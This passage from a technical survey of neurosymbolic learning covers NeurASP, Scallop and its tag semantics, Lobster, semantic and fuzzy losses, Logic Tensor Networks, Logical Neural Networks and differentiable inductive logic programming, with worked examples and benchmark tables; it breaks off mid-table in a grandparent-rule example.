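To train a network, NeurASP calls the solver Clingo to list every stable model that fits the label. *Extending Answer Set Programs with Neural Networks* (Yang, 2020) describes an earlier attempt to compile the programs into circuits, as DeepProbLog does. The construction Yang tried took time exponential in the number of atoms. On digit sums, listing the models was much faster than DeepProbLog, which built a new circuit for every pair of images in that comparison. Yang and colleagues note that DeepProbLog may be faster on other tasks.

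Rader and Russo (2026), in *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching*, found that much of the remaining computing time came from the implementation. As with DeepProbLog's circuits, one list of stable models per label is enough, which cut solver calls for digit sums from 30,000 to 19. They also replaced nested loops with operations on whole arrays. With 10,000 stable models, the time to calculate the gradients fell from 24 seconds to 0.03.

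They tested the new version on photographs of playing cards, where each of the 52 cards has its own value and the label is the total:

| | Two cards | Three cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average stable models per label | 27 | 950 | 40,130 |
| Training time, original NeurASP | 46 minutes | 3.9 days (estimated) | over 100 days (estimated) |
| Training time, new version | 6 minutes | 2.1 hours | 17.9 hours |
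| Correct totals | 97% | 83% | 60% |
| Correctly identified cards | 98% | 94% | 86% |

Most of the decline in correct totals comes from errors compounding across cards, because a total is normally right only if every card is right. With 86% accuracy per card, all four cards would be right about 55% of the time. Card accuracy itself falls because of a problem in learning. Rader and Russo point out that the network can reduce its loss on an example by moving towards any of the stable models, and with 40,000 of them, nearly all are wrong.

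Eiter, Inoue and Moriyama (2026), in *Neural Decision–Propagation for Answer Set Programming*, find stable models without the solver. Their procedure starts with the atoms that follow without any "not" condition. It then declares an undecided atom false, derives what follows, and repeats these two steps until every atom is decided. In the lamp program after heads, declaring blue false makes red true, which gives the stable model {heads, red}. Declaring both colours false makes both true, so the run ends in a contradiction. Eiter and colleagues prove that the runs without contradictions produce exactly the stable models.

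In the neural version, each atom has a degree of truth and a degree of falsity, both between 0 and 1. A recurrent network selects which atoms to push towards false, and fuzzy functions carry out the derivations. When all values are 0 or 1, each step matches the original procedure, so the definition of a stable model stays fixed while the system learns how to search for one. Intermediate values do not correspond to stable models. The system was more accurate than existing systems based on answer set programming and much faster at inference.

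### Datalog with tags

Datalog rules look like Prolog rules, but Prolog works backwards from a question, while Datalog starts with the known facts, applies every rule to them, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. For example, a route from *x* to *y* exists if there is an edge from *x* to *y*, or if there is a route from *x* to some *z* and an edge from *z* to *y*. Each round extends the known routes by one edge.

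*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) adds negation, counting and other forms of aggregation to this language. The negation must be stratified, meaning no relation may depend on its own negation, even indirectly. Scallop's compiler would therefore reject the two colour rules of the lamp program, where red depends on the absence of blue and blue on the absence of red.

Scallop's main addition is provenance. Every fact carries a tag, initially the network's score or something built from it. When a rule joins two facts, an "and" operation combines their tags, and when several rules derive the same fact, an "or" operation merges the results. A provenance consists of a type of tag, these two operations, a "not" operation, tags for true and false, and a test for when to stop repeating the rules. The user can switch provenances by name without changing the rules. In terms of the six parts, Scallop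 lets the user set the truth functions and much of the inference semantics separately from the formula structure.

#### Three ways to combine tags

Three of the options that Li and colleagues describe show how much the choice matters.

**Max-min** uses tags between 0 and 1. "And" takes the smaller tag, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the tag from 1. The result is a rough score, which Li and colleagues do not present as a true probability.

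**Add-multiply** multiplies tags for "and" and adds them for "or", cutting off any total above 1.

**Top-k proofs** tags each result with a list of proofs, keeping only the *k* most probable. Each proof is a set of basic facts that is enough to derive the result. At the end, the system calculates the exact probability that at least one of the remaining proofs holds.

In the small digit example, the sum 3 has two derivations. Either A is 1 and B is 2, with scores 0.7 and 0.6, or A is 2 and B is 1, with scores 0.2 and 0.2. The burglar alarm from the previous section is a harder test, with probabilities of 0.1 for a burglary, 0.2 for an earthquake, and 0.4 and 0.5 for John and Mary hearing the alarm. The last column gives each option's value for "John and Mary both call".

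| Option | "The sum is 3" | Digit scores that receive a gradient | "Both call" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 0.60 | B is 2 | 0.200 |
| Add-multiply | 0.46 | A is 1, A is 2, B is 1, B is 2 | 0.018 |
| Top-1 proof | 0.42 | A is 1, B is 2 | 0.040 |
| Top-2 proofs | 0.46 | A is 1, A is 2, B is 1, B is 2 | 0.056 |
| Exact probability | 0.46 | A is 1, A is 2, B is 1, B is 2 | 0.056 |

Add-multiply gets the digit sum right only because the two derivations exclude each other, since image A cannot be both a 1 and a 2. In the alarm program, it repeats the overlap error from the previous section, which makes the alarm's probability 0.3 instead of 0.28. It also multiplies John's 0.12 by Mary's 0.15, which counts the alarm twice, as if each had heard a separate one. The result is about a third of the correct value.

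Top-k proofs avoids this mistake because its tags record which facts a result depends on, and a fact that appears twice in a proof counts once. Keeping two proofs is enough to make both examples exact. For the digits, the user must also mark the readings of an image as mutually exclusive. Otherwise the system would treat them as independent, subtract an overlap that cannot occur, and get 0.443.

The gradients differ even more than the values. Max-min only takes minimums and maximums, so the gradient reaches just one input, which in the example is the 0.6 for "B is 2". Training on the log-probability would then teach the network that image B is a 2 and nothing about image A. With the top-1 proof, the value is 0.7 × 0.6, and increasing it trains the network as if A were labelled 1 and B were labelled 2. Exact inference leaves 9% of the probability on the other reading, whereas top-1 leaves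 none. If the images actually show a 2 and a 1, top-1 therefore pushes the network more strongly in the wrong direction than exact inference does.

#### Recursion and the stopping test

The stopping test matters when a program has recursive rules. Li and colleagues trace max-min through a small maze where Pac-Man must reach a cell without meeting an enemy. A route first appears in round two, but it passes through a cell that almost certainly holds an enemy, so the route's tag is 0.1. A route tagged 0.2 appears in round four, and a long detour tagged 0.9 appears in round six. Ordinary Datalog would stop after four rounds because it checks only whether a route exists. Max-min continues until the tags stop changing. Add-multiply stops as soon as there are no new facts, even if the tags could still change, which makes it less suitable for complex recursive programs.

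In a full version of the maze game, the agent learned from images and a reward for reaching the goal. With top-1 proof, it succeeded in 99.4% of games after 50 training games, while a purely neural agent succeeded in 84.9% after 50,000. The gap mostly reflects the rules for moving and avoiding enemies in Scallop's program, just as DeepProbLog's advantage mostly reflected its addition rule.

#### Choosing the number of proofs

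A large enough *k* makes the answer exact, but the cost can rise steeply. Li and colleagues measured the training time per pass through the data, in seconds:

| Option | Sum of two digits | Sum of four digits |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 34 | 34 |
| Add-multiply | 88 | 154 |
| Top-3 proofs | 72 | 77 |
| Top-10 proofs | 185 | 4,329 |

The Scallop paper recommends starting with three proofs and tuning that choice like any other setting. Top-k proofs gave the best accuracy on six of the tasks compared, add-multiply on two and max-min on one. The semantics that gives the most accurate probabilities may therefore not be the best one for training a network.

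### Comparing the systems' speed

Li and colleagues also report that DeepProbLog needed 21,430 seconds per pass on two-digit sums, about 300 times as long as Scallop with three proofs. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, found almost no difference on the same task. They compared DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS, a Python framework in which the user writes logical constraints over a graph of concepts. Each cell gives the training time and the testing time in milliseconds per example, followed by the memory used in training in megabytes:

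| Task | DeepProbLog | Scallop | DomiKnowS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sums | 5.8 / 3.2 / 740 | 6.5 / 2.4 / 581 | 37.7 / 2.3 / 574 |
| Toy entity recognition | 20.7 / 20.5 / 3,767 | 1.5 / 1.1 / 297 | 14.9 / 14.3 / 577 |
| Properties of number lists | 5.5 / 5.1 / 1,588 | 0.9 / 0.2 / 345 | 77.5 / 69.6 / 1,039 |
| Simple visual question | 755 / 364 / 1,346 | 13.2 / 22.7 / 768 | 81.0 / 60.5 / 1,413 |

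In the entity task, the system receives artificial data for three people and three places, and has to learn who is a real person and who works where from whether two combined statements are true. In the number task, it has to determine whether two lists of six numbers have certain properties and are related in a certain way. In the visual task, it always has to determine whether there is a red shape above a blue circle.

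The gap is largest on the visual question, at 755 milliseconds against 13. The answer is yes if any pair of objects in the picture fits, and the possible proofs overlap because one blue circle can belong to several pairs. Exact inference has to separate these overlaps, which probably explains much of DeepProbLog's time. Digit sums have few proofs, and these never overlap, so exact inference is fast there.

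Sinha and colleagues credit Scallop's speed to its implementation in Rust and to Datalog's ability to keep only the best results. They blame DomiKnowS's slow training on loading the whole graph of data into memory. But the figures also reflect differences other than the systems' reasoning. For the number lists, the DeepProbLog program defines eight queries, one for each combination of properties and relation, while the Scallop program defines one general query. Scallop also takes longer to test than to train on the visual task, which is odd because training involves more work. The table covers time and memory but not accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy an approximate semantics might lose.

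On digit sums, the two studies report similar times for Scallop but very different times for DeepProbLog. Even if a pass covered 30,000 pairs, the DeepProbLog figure from Li and colleagues works out to about 0.7 seconds per pair, over a hundred times what Sinha and colleagues measured. Reusing stored compiled circuits could explain a gap this large, so a speed comparison means little without the settings of both systems.

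### Scallop on a graphics processor

Scallop runs its logic on the CPU, while the neural network runs on a GPU. *Lobster* (Biberstein, Devietti and colleagues, 2025) runs the logic on the GPU too. It translates existing Scallop programs into simple operations on whole columns of data, which a GPU can carry out in parallel. Across eight applications, it was on average 5.3 times as fast as Scallop.

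Lobster trained 1.2 to 16 times as fast as Scallop. The gain varied because Lobster sped up the reasoning but not the neural network. On Pathfinder, the task of deciding whether dashed lines connect two dots in an image, training took 32 hours instead of 41. The maze game gained most because much of its training time goes to reasoning. In a separate test of RNA structure prediction, Lobster was 40% slower than Scallop on the shortest sequence but often more than a hundred times as fast on longer ones.

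Lobster supports max-min, add-multiply and top-1 proof, but not larger values of *k*. On a GPU, the memory for each tag has to be fixed in advance, so every proof has a maximum size, which Biberstein and colleagues set at 300 facts. They found one proof sufficient for most practical applications, and Lobster gave the same results as Scallop on the training tasks, where both used top-1. But a user who had been training with three proofs would also change the inference semantics by moving to Lobster. In the digit example, the probability of the label would fall from 0.46 to 0.42, and two of the four digit scores would no longer receive a gradient.

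## Connectives as numerical functions: fuzzy losses and Logical Neural Networks

DeepProbLog, NeurASP and Scallop evaluate the user's rules whenever they answer a question. Other systems treat a formula as a differentiable numerical function of truth values or probabilities between 0 and 1. The formula can serve as a training loss for a separate network, as in semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, or become a network itself, as in Logical Neural Networks.

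### Formulas as training losses

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define semantic loss, the constraint method from the first section, for a formula φ and network scores *p*. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$L(\varphi, p) = -\ln \sum_{x \,\models\, \varphi} \;\prod_{i:\,x_i=1} p_i \prod_{i:\,x_i=0} (1-p_i).$$

The sum covers every true/false assignment *x* that satisfies φ. This is the same weighted model counting that DeepProbLog does, with each score treated as the probability of an independent yes-or-no event.

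The simplest constraint says that exactly one class is correct. With scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for three classes, the three assignments that satisfy it have probabilities 0.024, 0.504 and 0.054. These add up to 0.582, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of this sum, 0.54. A network that gives each class a score of 1/3 has a loss of 0.81, and a fully confident one has a loss of 0. The loss doesn't depend on which class is correct, so it also works on unlabelled images, where it pushes the network towards a confident answer.

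Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with labels for only 100 of the training images. Accuracy was 78.5% without the semantic loss and 98.4% with it. When every image had a label, the semantic loss made no difference.

Two harder tasks have more structured outputs. In one, a network marked the edges of the shortest path across a small grid, and the constraint required a valid path between the two end points. In the other, a network used a person's ranking of six types of sushi to predict how that person would rank four others, and the constraint required a proper ranking.

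| | All outputs correct | Individual outputs correct | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, plain network | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Path, with semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| Ranking, plain network | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Ranking, with semantic loss | 13.6% | 72.4% | 55.3% |

The constraint helped a great deal, but 30% of the predicted paths and 45% of the predicted rankings were still invalid. The formula influenced the weights only during training, so the network could output anything at test time. Derkinderen and colleagues call this a soft bias, in contrast to the hard bias of a rule that computes the answer.

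### Three functions for "and"

Model counting can take a lot of computation, as in the DeepProbLog experiments. Fuzzy losses avoid it by applying the Gödel, product or Łukasiewicz functions directly to the scores. For "and", these are min(x, y), xy and max(0, x + y − 1). Each has a matching function for "implies". When the premise x is greater than the conclusion y, Gödel implication returns y, product implication returns y/x, and Łukasiewicz implication returns 1 − x + y. Otherwise, all three return 1.

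| Functions | "x and y" at (0.7, 0.7) | Gradient on x, y | "x implies y" at (0.7, 0.4) | Gradient on x, y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.70 | 1 on one input, 0 on the other | 0.40 | 0, 1 |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.57 | −0.82, 1.43 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.40 | 1, 1 | 0.70 | −1, 1 |

Gödel "and", like max-min in Scallop, trains only one input at a time. Łukasiewicz "and" trains all its inputs equally, but only when its value is above 0. According to *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), this requires *n* inputs to add up to more than *n* − 1. Ten inputs of 0.8 add up to only 8, so the result is 0 and no input gets a gradient. Their product is 0.11, and each input gets a gradient of 0.13.

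The functions for "implies" raise a separate problem. Suppose a user writes the rule that smokers get cancer, and a network gives a person 0.7 for smoking and 0.4 for cancer. Training can satisfy the rule better by raising the cancer score or by lowering the smoking score. The Gödel function only raises the cancer score, even if the network was wrong about smoking. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a doctoral thesis, reports an imbalance between these two directions in fuzzy losses. An earlier comparison, *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020), introduced a new family of implications based on such analyses.

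None of the three keeps all the laws of ordinary logic. "x and x" equals x only under Gödel, and "x implies y" equals "not x, or y" only under Łukasiewicz. The value of a fuzzy loss can therefore depend on how the user writes the formula, while semantic loss is the same for any two equivalent formulas. For example, when Xu and colleagues tried to build a fuzzy version of "exactly one class", one reasonable encoding gave the constant value 1.

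The Łukasiewicz "or" adds its inputs and caps the sum at 1, so "at least one class" is fully true whenever the scores add up to 1. "Not both A and B" is also fully true, because two of those scores can never add up to more than 1. A network that gives each of three classes a score of one third therefore fully satisfies the constraint that exactly one class is true, and learns nothing from it.

### Logic Tensor Networks

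*Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) builds a full logical language on fuzzy functions. A constant, such as the name of a particular person, stands for a list of numbers. A predicate stands for a function, which can be a neural network, that takes such lists and returns a truth value between 0 and 1. A variable stands for a finite batch of examples. The user writes formulas, and training adjusts the networks to make the formulas as true as possible.

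"For all" needs a function that combines the truth values of many examples. Taking the minimum would train on only one example at a time, and multiplying the values over a large batch would give a result close to 0. Badreddine and colleagues use a generalised mean with an adjustable exponent. For truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, an exponent of 1 gives 0.7 (the ordinary average), an exponent of 2 gives 0.59, and very large exponents give values close to the minimum, 0.3. By choosing the exponent, the user decides how much a few exceptions count against a rule.

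The user can also choose among Gödel, product and Łukasiewicz connectives. *LTNtorch* (2024), a later PyTorch implementation, offers all three and describes the product version as better suited to gradient-based training. Training doesn't change the connectives or write formulas. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) describes the method as a continuous form of abduction, which fills in missing facts so that the given rules come out as true as possible.

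As with semantic loss, the trained predicates may violate the formulas on a new example. The user can still compute how true a formula is, because the predicates and connectives remain available. Badreddine and colleagues also describe a stricter test of whether a statement follows from the knowledge, which searches for a setting that satisfies the knowledge but not the statement.

### One neuron for each symbol and connective

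*Logical Neural Networks*, by researchers at IBM, treats the logical formula itself as the network. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* argues that the function for each connective should be learned in training rather than chosen by the user.

In the burglar alarm example, the formula "burglary or earthquake, implies alarm" becomes a network of five neurons, one for each of the three propositions and one each for "or" and "implies". If another formula also mentions the alarm, both formulas share one alarm neuron. When formulas contain predicates and variables, each neuron keeps a table with one row for each instance.

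A neuron for "and" computes

$$f\Big(\beta - \sum_i w_i\,(1 - x_i)\Big),$$

where in the simplest version *f* cuts off values below 0 and above 1. The term 1 − x measures how far an input falls short of fully true. The neuron adds up these shortfalls, multiplies each by a weight, and subtracts the total from the bias β. With every weight and β equal to 1, this is the Łukasiewicz function. Raising a weight makes the result more sensitive to that input. "Or" follows from "and" and "not", since "x or y" means "not (not x and not y)", and "x implies y" is computed as "not x, or y". "Not" has no parameters and simply returns 1 − x.

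### Bounds on truth and two-way inference

Each neuron holds a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. A proposition without evidence starts at [0, 1], and formulas usually start at [1, 1], meaning fully true. A threshold α between ½ and 1 determines which values count as true or false. With α = 0.7, values of at least 0.7 are true and values of at most 0.3 are false.

| State | Lower bound | Upper bound | Example |
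|---|---|---|---|
| True | at least α | at least α | [0.8, 1] |
| False | at most 1 − α | at most 1 − α | [0, 0.2] |
| Unknown | at most 1 − α | at least α | [0.1, 0.9] |
| Contradiction | higher than the upper bound | | [0.9, 0.1] |

Intermediate bounds such as [0.6, 0.9] count as more true than not.

Inference alternates between an upward pass, which computes the bounds of each formula from its parts, and a downward pass, which uses the bounds of a formula to tighten those of its parts. Suppose the burglary neuron has bounds [0.9, 1], nothing is known about an earthquake or the alarm, and the weights are all 1. The upward pass gives "burglary or earthquake" a lower bound of 0.9. The implication is fully true and its premise is at least 0.9, so the downward pass gives the alarm a lower bound of 0.9.

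Inference in the same network also runs in the other direction. If the alarm has the bounds [0, 0.1] and nothing else is known, the downward pass gives both the burglary and the earthquake an upper bound of 0.1. If neither a burglary nor an earthquake has happened, the alarm stays at [0, 1], because the formula doesn't rule out other causes. ProbLog would treat the alarm as false, since no rule derives it.

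Each pass can only tighten the bounds, so on a finite set of propositions they converge. A variant uses different functions for the lower and upper bounds, which makes them bounds on probability. For the earlier alarm program, with probabilities of 0.1 for a burglary and 0.2 for an earthquake, it gives [0.2, 0.3] for "burglary or earthquake". ProbLog assumes that the two events are independent, so it gets a single number, 0.28, which lies inside this range.

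The bounds are reliable but not always as tight as possible. Take the formulas "a or b", "a implies c" and "b implies c", all fully true, with nothing known about a, b or c. In ordinary logic c must be true, because at least one of a and b is. But the two passes leave c at [0, 1], since neither a nor b has a lower bound above 0. *Foundations of Reasoning with Uncertainty via Real-valued Logics* (2020) proves that sound and complete inference exists for Logical Neural Networks, but this inference relies on a separate algorithm.

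### Keeping an "and" neuron an "and"

With arbitrary weights, the formula for "and" could behave like any number of functions. *Logical Neural Networks* therefore restricts the weights and bias so that true and false inputs give the right results. For an "and" neuron with non-negative weights, the restrictions are:

- One false input must make the result false. The hardest case is one input of 1 − α with all the others at 1, which gives β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α for every weight.
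- If all the inputs are true, the result must be true. The hardest case is every input at exactly α, which gives β − (1 − α)Σwᵢ ≥ α.

For α = 0.7 and two inputs of equal weight *w*, the conditions become β ≤ 0.3 + 0.7w and β ≥ 0.7 + 0.6w. Both can hold only if 0.7 + 0.6w ≤ 0.3 + 0.7w, so *w* must be at least 4. At w = 4, β must be exactly 3.1. The plain Łukasiewicz function, with *w* and β equal to 1, fails the second condition. For two true inputs of 0.7, it returns 0.4, which is neither true nor false.

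| Inputs | Łukasiewicz | w = 4, β = 3.1 | Tailored activation, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |

The weight of 4 makes the neuron behave almost like a switch. The conditions do not constrain the result between the two thresholds, so "true and half-true" comes out as fully true. The last column uses a different activation function, described below.

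#### Why more inputs need a higher threshold

The neuron's output depends only on the total weighted shortfall. With equal weights, *n* barely true inputs have a total shortfall of n(1 − α). One clearly false input among fully true ones has a shortfall of α. The result has to be true in the first case and false in the second, so the first total must be smaller. This requires n(1 − α) < α, or α > n/(n + 1).

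Unequal weights don't help. Let *w* be the smallest weight. The conditions require β ≤ 1 − α + αw and β ≥ α + n(1 − α)w, because all the weights together add up to at least *nw*. Combining them gives

$$2\alpha - 1 \;\le\; w\,\big((n+1)\alpha - n\big).$$

The left side is positive because α is above ½, so the bracket must be positive. This gives the same limit and the smallest possible weight, (2α − 1) / ((n + 1)α − n). With α = 0.7, a neuron can have at most two inputs, and with α = 0.9 at most eight. The weights grow as the number of inputs approaches the limit. At α = 0.9, the smallest equal weight is about 1.1 for two inputs and 8 for eight.

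A user could split a long "and" into a chain of two-input neurons, which work with any α above ⅔. The IBM researchers kept it as one neuron because that gives a simpler formula tree and there is more than one way to split it.

#### The tailored activation

The conditions also make training harder. Ordinary gradient descent can violate them, so training needs constrained optimisation. The gradient is zero in the cut-off regions. The conditions also prevent any weight from reaching 0, so training can't remove an irrelevant input unless they are relaxed with slack variables, which add a penalty to the loss.

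The tailored activation solves these problems by changing *f* instead of restricting the weights. For "and", it takes the weighted sum s = Σwᵢxᵢ and draws straight lines through four points:

| Weighted sum s | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| Σw − αw_max | 1 − α |
| αΣw | α |
| Σw | 1 |

Here w_max is the largest weight. With two weights of 1 and α = 0.7, the middle points are at sums of 1.3 and 1.4. The result rises steeply between them, as in the constrained version, but it keeps a gentler slope on both sides, so the gradient is never zero. The bias is no longer needed, and the weights only have to be non-negative.

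The limit on α remains, however, because the second point has to lie to the left of the third, which requires Σw − αw_max < αΣw. For equal weights, this is again α > n/(n + 1). The tailored function still takes only a weighted sum as input, and no function of that sum can separate the two cases above if they overlap. Unequal weights loosen the limit, because the second point depends only on the largest weight, but they also weaken the logic.

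### What training can and cannot change

Training minimises an ordinary task loss plus a penalty for contradictions. The penalty sums, over all neurons, any amount by which the lower bound exceeds the upper bound. Suppose there was a burglary but the alarm stayed silent, so the data give burglary the bounds [0.9, 1] and the alarm the bounds [0, 0.1]. After the first passes, the alarm has a lower bound of 0.9 and an upper bound of 0.1, so it adds 0.8 to the loss. If inference continues, the conflict spreads to the earthquake neuron, although the data contain nothing about an earthquake. *Logical Neural Networks* describes stopping inference at the first contradiction as one remedy.

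Training can reduce the penalty by adjusting the connectives' weights and by loosening the bounds on facts or whole formulas. It can't write a new formula or add an atom to an existing one, so the user still supplies the formulas and the vocabulary. The architecture determines the inference semantics and the general shape of each truth function, and training adjusts that shape within limits. The bounds on formulas act as rule weights that training can set.

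Learning which atoms belong in a formula requires the user to supply a template with more atoms than needed. An atom drops out of the formula when its weight falls to 0. The next section covers this approach.

### The 2020 experiments

All the experiments in *Logical Neural Networks* began with symbolic facts, and none involved images or other raw data.

The first used a small artificial world of eight people, with facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2016), the first paper on that system, had already used the same data with five general rules, which the IBM researchers call axioms. The table shows how true each system found the axioms after training, in percent:

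| Axiom | Logic Tensor Networks | Logical Neural Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a friend | 100 | 100 |
| Nobody is their own friend | 98 | 83–98 |
| Friendship is mutual | 90 | 96–97 |
| Friends of smokers smoke | 96 | 65–100 |
| Smokers get cancer | 77 | 57–100 |

The biggest difference is in the axiom "friends of smokers smoke", which conflicts with some of the data. The IBM researchers suggest that Logic Tensor Networks rated it highly because the system had not inferred that all the friendships are mutual. A second version added three axioms that a Markov logic program had learned from the data. Two of these and two of the original axioms produced 121 contradictions, and training removed all of them by loosening axioms and facts.

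Most of the change came from the bounds, and little from the learned connectives. In the version with eight axioms, the trained weights stayed between 0.96 and 1. Training without adjustable weights gave a slightly lower final loss for both sets of axioms, 0.432 against 0.435 with five axioms and 0.429 against 0.461 with eight. With only eight people and no separate test data, the experiment shows that training can make inconsistent knowledge consistent, but not that the result is more accurate.

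The second experiment tested deduction with the Lehigh University Benchmark, which has 102,707 artificial facts about a university and 14 standard queries. The 257-node network found all the correct answers and no wrong ones, as did Stardog, a conventional reasoner. Two other conventional systems, Virtuoso and Blazegraph, also gave no wrong answers but found on average only 72% and 78% of the correct ones.

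The IBM researchers then added a false axiom, that people receive their degrees from people instead of universities, and a correct one, that no person is a university. The false axiom caused a contradiction at its own node. After the researchers' procedure reduced that node's weight, the network again answered all 14 queries correctly. A conventional reasoner typically reports an inconsistency and stops until someone corrects it.

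The third experiment used the common-sense section of TPTP, a large library of problems for automated theorem provers. The section has 937 problems in the right format, but only 25 were left after the researchers removed those that needed functions or equality, which the network didn't support. The network proved all 25 within seconds. All of them had a difficulty rating of 1, and ratings in that section run up to 100, so the result is little evidence of how the network would do on harder theorems.

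### Does every neuron have a meaning?

According to the paper's abstract, every neuron has a meaning as part of a formula. This is clearly true of the network's layout before training, since each neuron corresponds to one symbol or connective. It is less clear that a neuron keeps this meaning after training changes its weights and bounds.

With the original conditions, an "and" neuron gives the right result for clearly true and clearly false inputs, whatever its weights. The tailored activation does not guarantee this when the weights differ. For example, with α = 0.7 and weights of 1 and 0.25, a fully true first input and a fully false second input give a weighted sum of 1 and a result of 0.8, which counts as true even though "true and false" should be false. The main text of the paper says that classical inputs always give classical results with this function, but the supplement acknowledges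 the exception and defends it as what a low weight ought to mean.

*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) raises a related objection. It argues that IBM's neurons correspond to connectives only approximately, because their weights can take any value. For example, a neuron with weights of 1 and 0.25 computes neither "x and y" nor "x" alone. The paper's own networks end up with weights that match a Łukasiewicz connective exactly.

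Loosening axioms has a similar effect on whole formulas. After training, "smokers get cancer" had a lower bound of 57%. The threshold in that experiment was 1, so the axiom had gone from true to only more true than not. Its wording had not changed, so a reader who went by the words alone would overestimate how much the network relies on it. Two of the eight people, probably recorded as smokers without cancer, ended up with bounds of 58–82% for smoking and 16–42% for cancer. If so, training also weakened the facts that conflicted with the axiom.

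The user names the propositions. If a neural network supplied the truth value of "smokes" from a photograph, the logic would still use that value for smoking, regardless of what in the photograph the network had responded to.

*Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks* (Graf and Emami, 2024) reports more encouraging evidence from tests on heating and cooling in simulated buildings. In the simplest test, the user wrote the template "if it is hot and *fake*, turn on the air conditioning", where *fake* had random truth values. Training reduced the weight of *fake* to 0, leaving "if it is hot, turn on the air conditioning". Training also reduced a second template, which had two fake conditions and a condition on the price of power, to the correct rule.

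The learned weights almost always converged to 0 or 1, so the trained neurons could be read as ordinary logic. Graf and Emami note that the best rule in these tests was an exact logical rule by design, and they expect that other problems could have optimal weights between 0 and 1. They also had to gradually sharpen the neurons' response during training, because a sharp threshold can be read as logic but makes gradient descent unstable.

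### Later uses

Other researchers have extended the design and tested it on small problems. *Extending Logical Neural Networks using First-Order Theories* (2022) adds first-order theories, which are sets of axioms for particular symbols. *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (2024) uses these neurons to predict diabetes from a patient's measurements and learns the parameters of the connectives. Graf and Emami report that earlier work applied the networks to simple text-based games, in one case to learn a model of the game that a conventional planner could use.

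*Towards Efficient Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2024) profiles Logical Neural Networks and six other systems to guide the design of computer hardware. The name is easy to confuse with that of the logic gate networks described earlier, whose neurons are also logical operations. According to *Predicate Neuron* (2026), logic gate networks use gates to make a fast classifier, whereas Logical Neural Networks use them to reason with symbols.

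## Rules learned by gradient descent from symbolic facts

Logical Neural Networks can adjust how a connective behaves, but the user still writes the formulas. Inductive logic programming aims to learn the formulas from examples. The learner receives background facts, positive examples that the rules should derive, and negative examples that they should not. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, illustrate this with a family. The background facts state who is whose mother or father, such as "i is the mother of a" and "a is the father of b". "i is a grandparent of b" is a positive example, and "a is a grandparent of b" is a negative one.

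A solution is any set of rules that, together with the facts, derives every positive example and no negative one. If the facts used only the predicate *parent*, one rule would be enough: X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. *GLIDR* (2025) gives this rule as its standard example.

Classical systems search for rules that fit every example, so one wrong label can exclude the intended rule. Gradient descent minimises a loss, so it can tolerate some errors. The systems below start from symbolic facts because learners that start from raw data usually need labels for the intermediate features, as *Differentiable Rule Induction from Raw Sequence Inputs* (2026) points out.

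### Differentiable inductive logic programming

Evans and Grefenstette described differentiable inductive logic programming (∂ILP) in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*. The user first writes a template that sets how many new predicates the system may invent and how many arguments each takes. For each rule, the template sets how many extra variables the body may contain and whether the body may use predicates that the system is still learning. It also sets the number of rounds of deduction.

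The program then generates every rule that fits the templates. To keep the list short, ∂ILP allows two rules per predicate and two atoms per body, and it doesn't allow references to particular objects in rules. With a single two-argument predicate in the background facts, one template produces 8 candidate rules, and another that allows an extra variable and a learned predicate produces 58. ∂ILP gives a weight to each pair made of one candidate from each template, for a total of 8 × 58 = 464 weights. An earlier version with one weight per rule needed less memory but got stuck on harder tasks.

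A softmax function turns the weights into positive shares that add up to 1. Deduction then works on truth values between 0 and 1, starting with 1 for the known facts and 0 for everything else. Each round has four steps:

1. For each candidate rule and each possible conclusion, multiply the truth values of the two body atoms. If several instances of the rule reach the same conclusion, keep the largest product.
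2. For each pair of rules, keep the larger of the two results.
3. Average the results of all the pairs, using their shares as weights.
4. Combine the average *y* with the conclusion's previous value *x* as x + y − xy.

After the last round, the loss is −ln(value) for a positive example and −ln(1 − value) for a negative one. Every operation between the weights and the loss is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust the weights.

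### A worked example

Suppose i is a parent of a, and a is a parent of b and c. To keep the numbers small, assume there are only three candidate rules, *grandparent* needs just one of them, and deduction runs for one round. The examples are "i is a grandparent of b" (positive), "a is a grandparent of b" (negative) and "b is a grandparent of c" (negative).

| Candidate rule for "X is a grandparent of Y" | Example it derives | Share at the start | After 1 step | After 10 steps |
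|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is a parent of some Z, and Z is a parent of Y | i, b | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| X is a parent of Y | a, b | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Some Z is a parent of both X and Y | b, c | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

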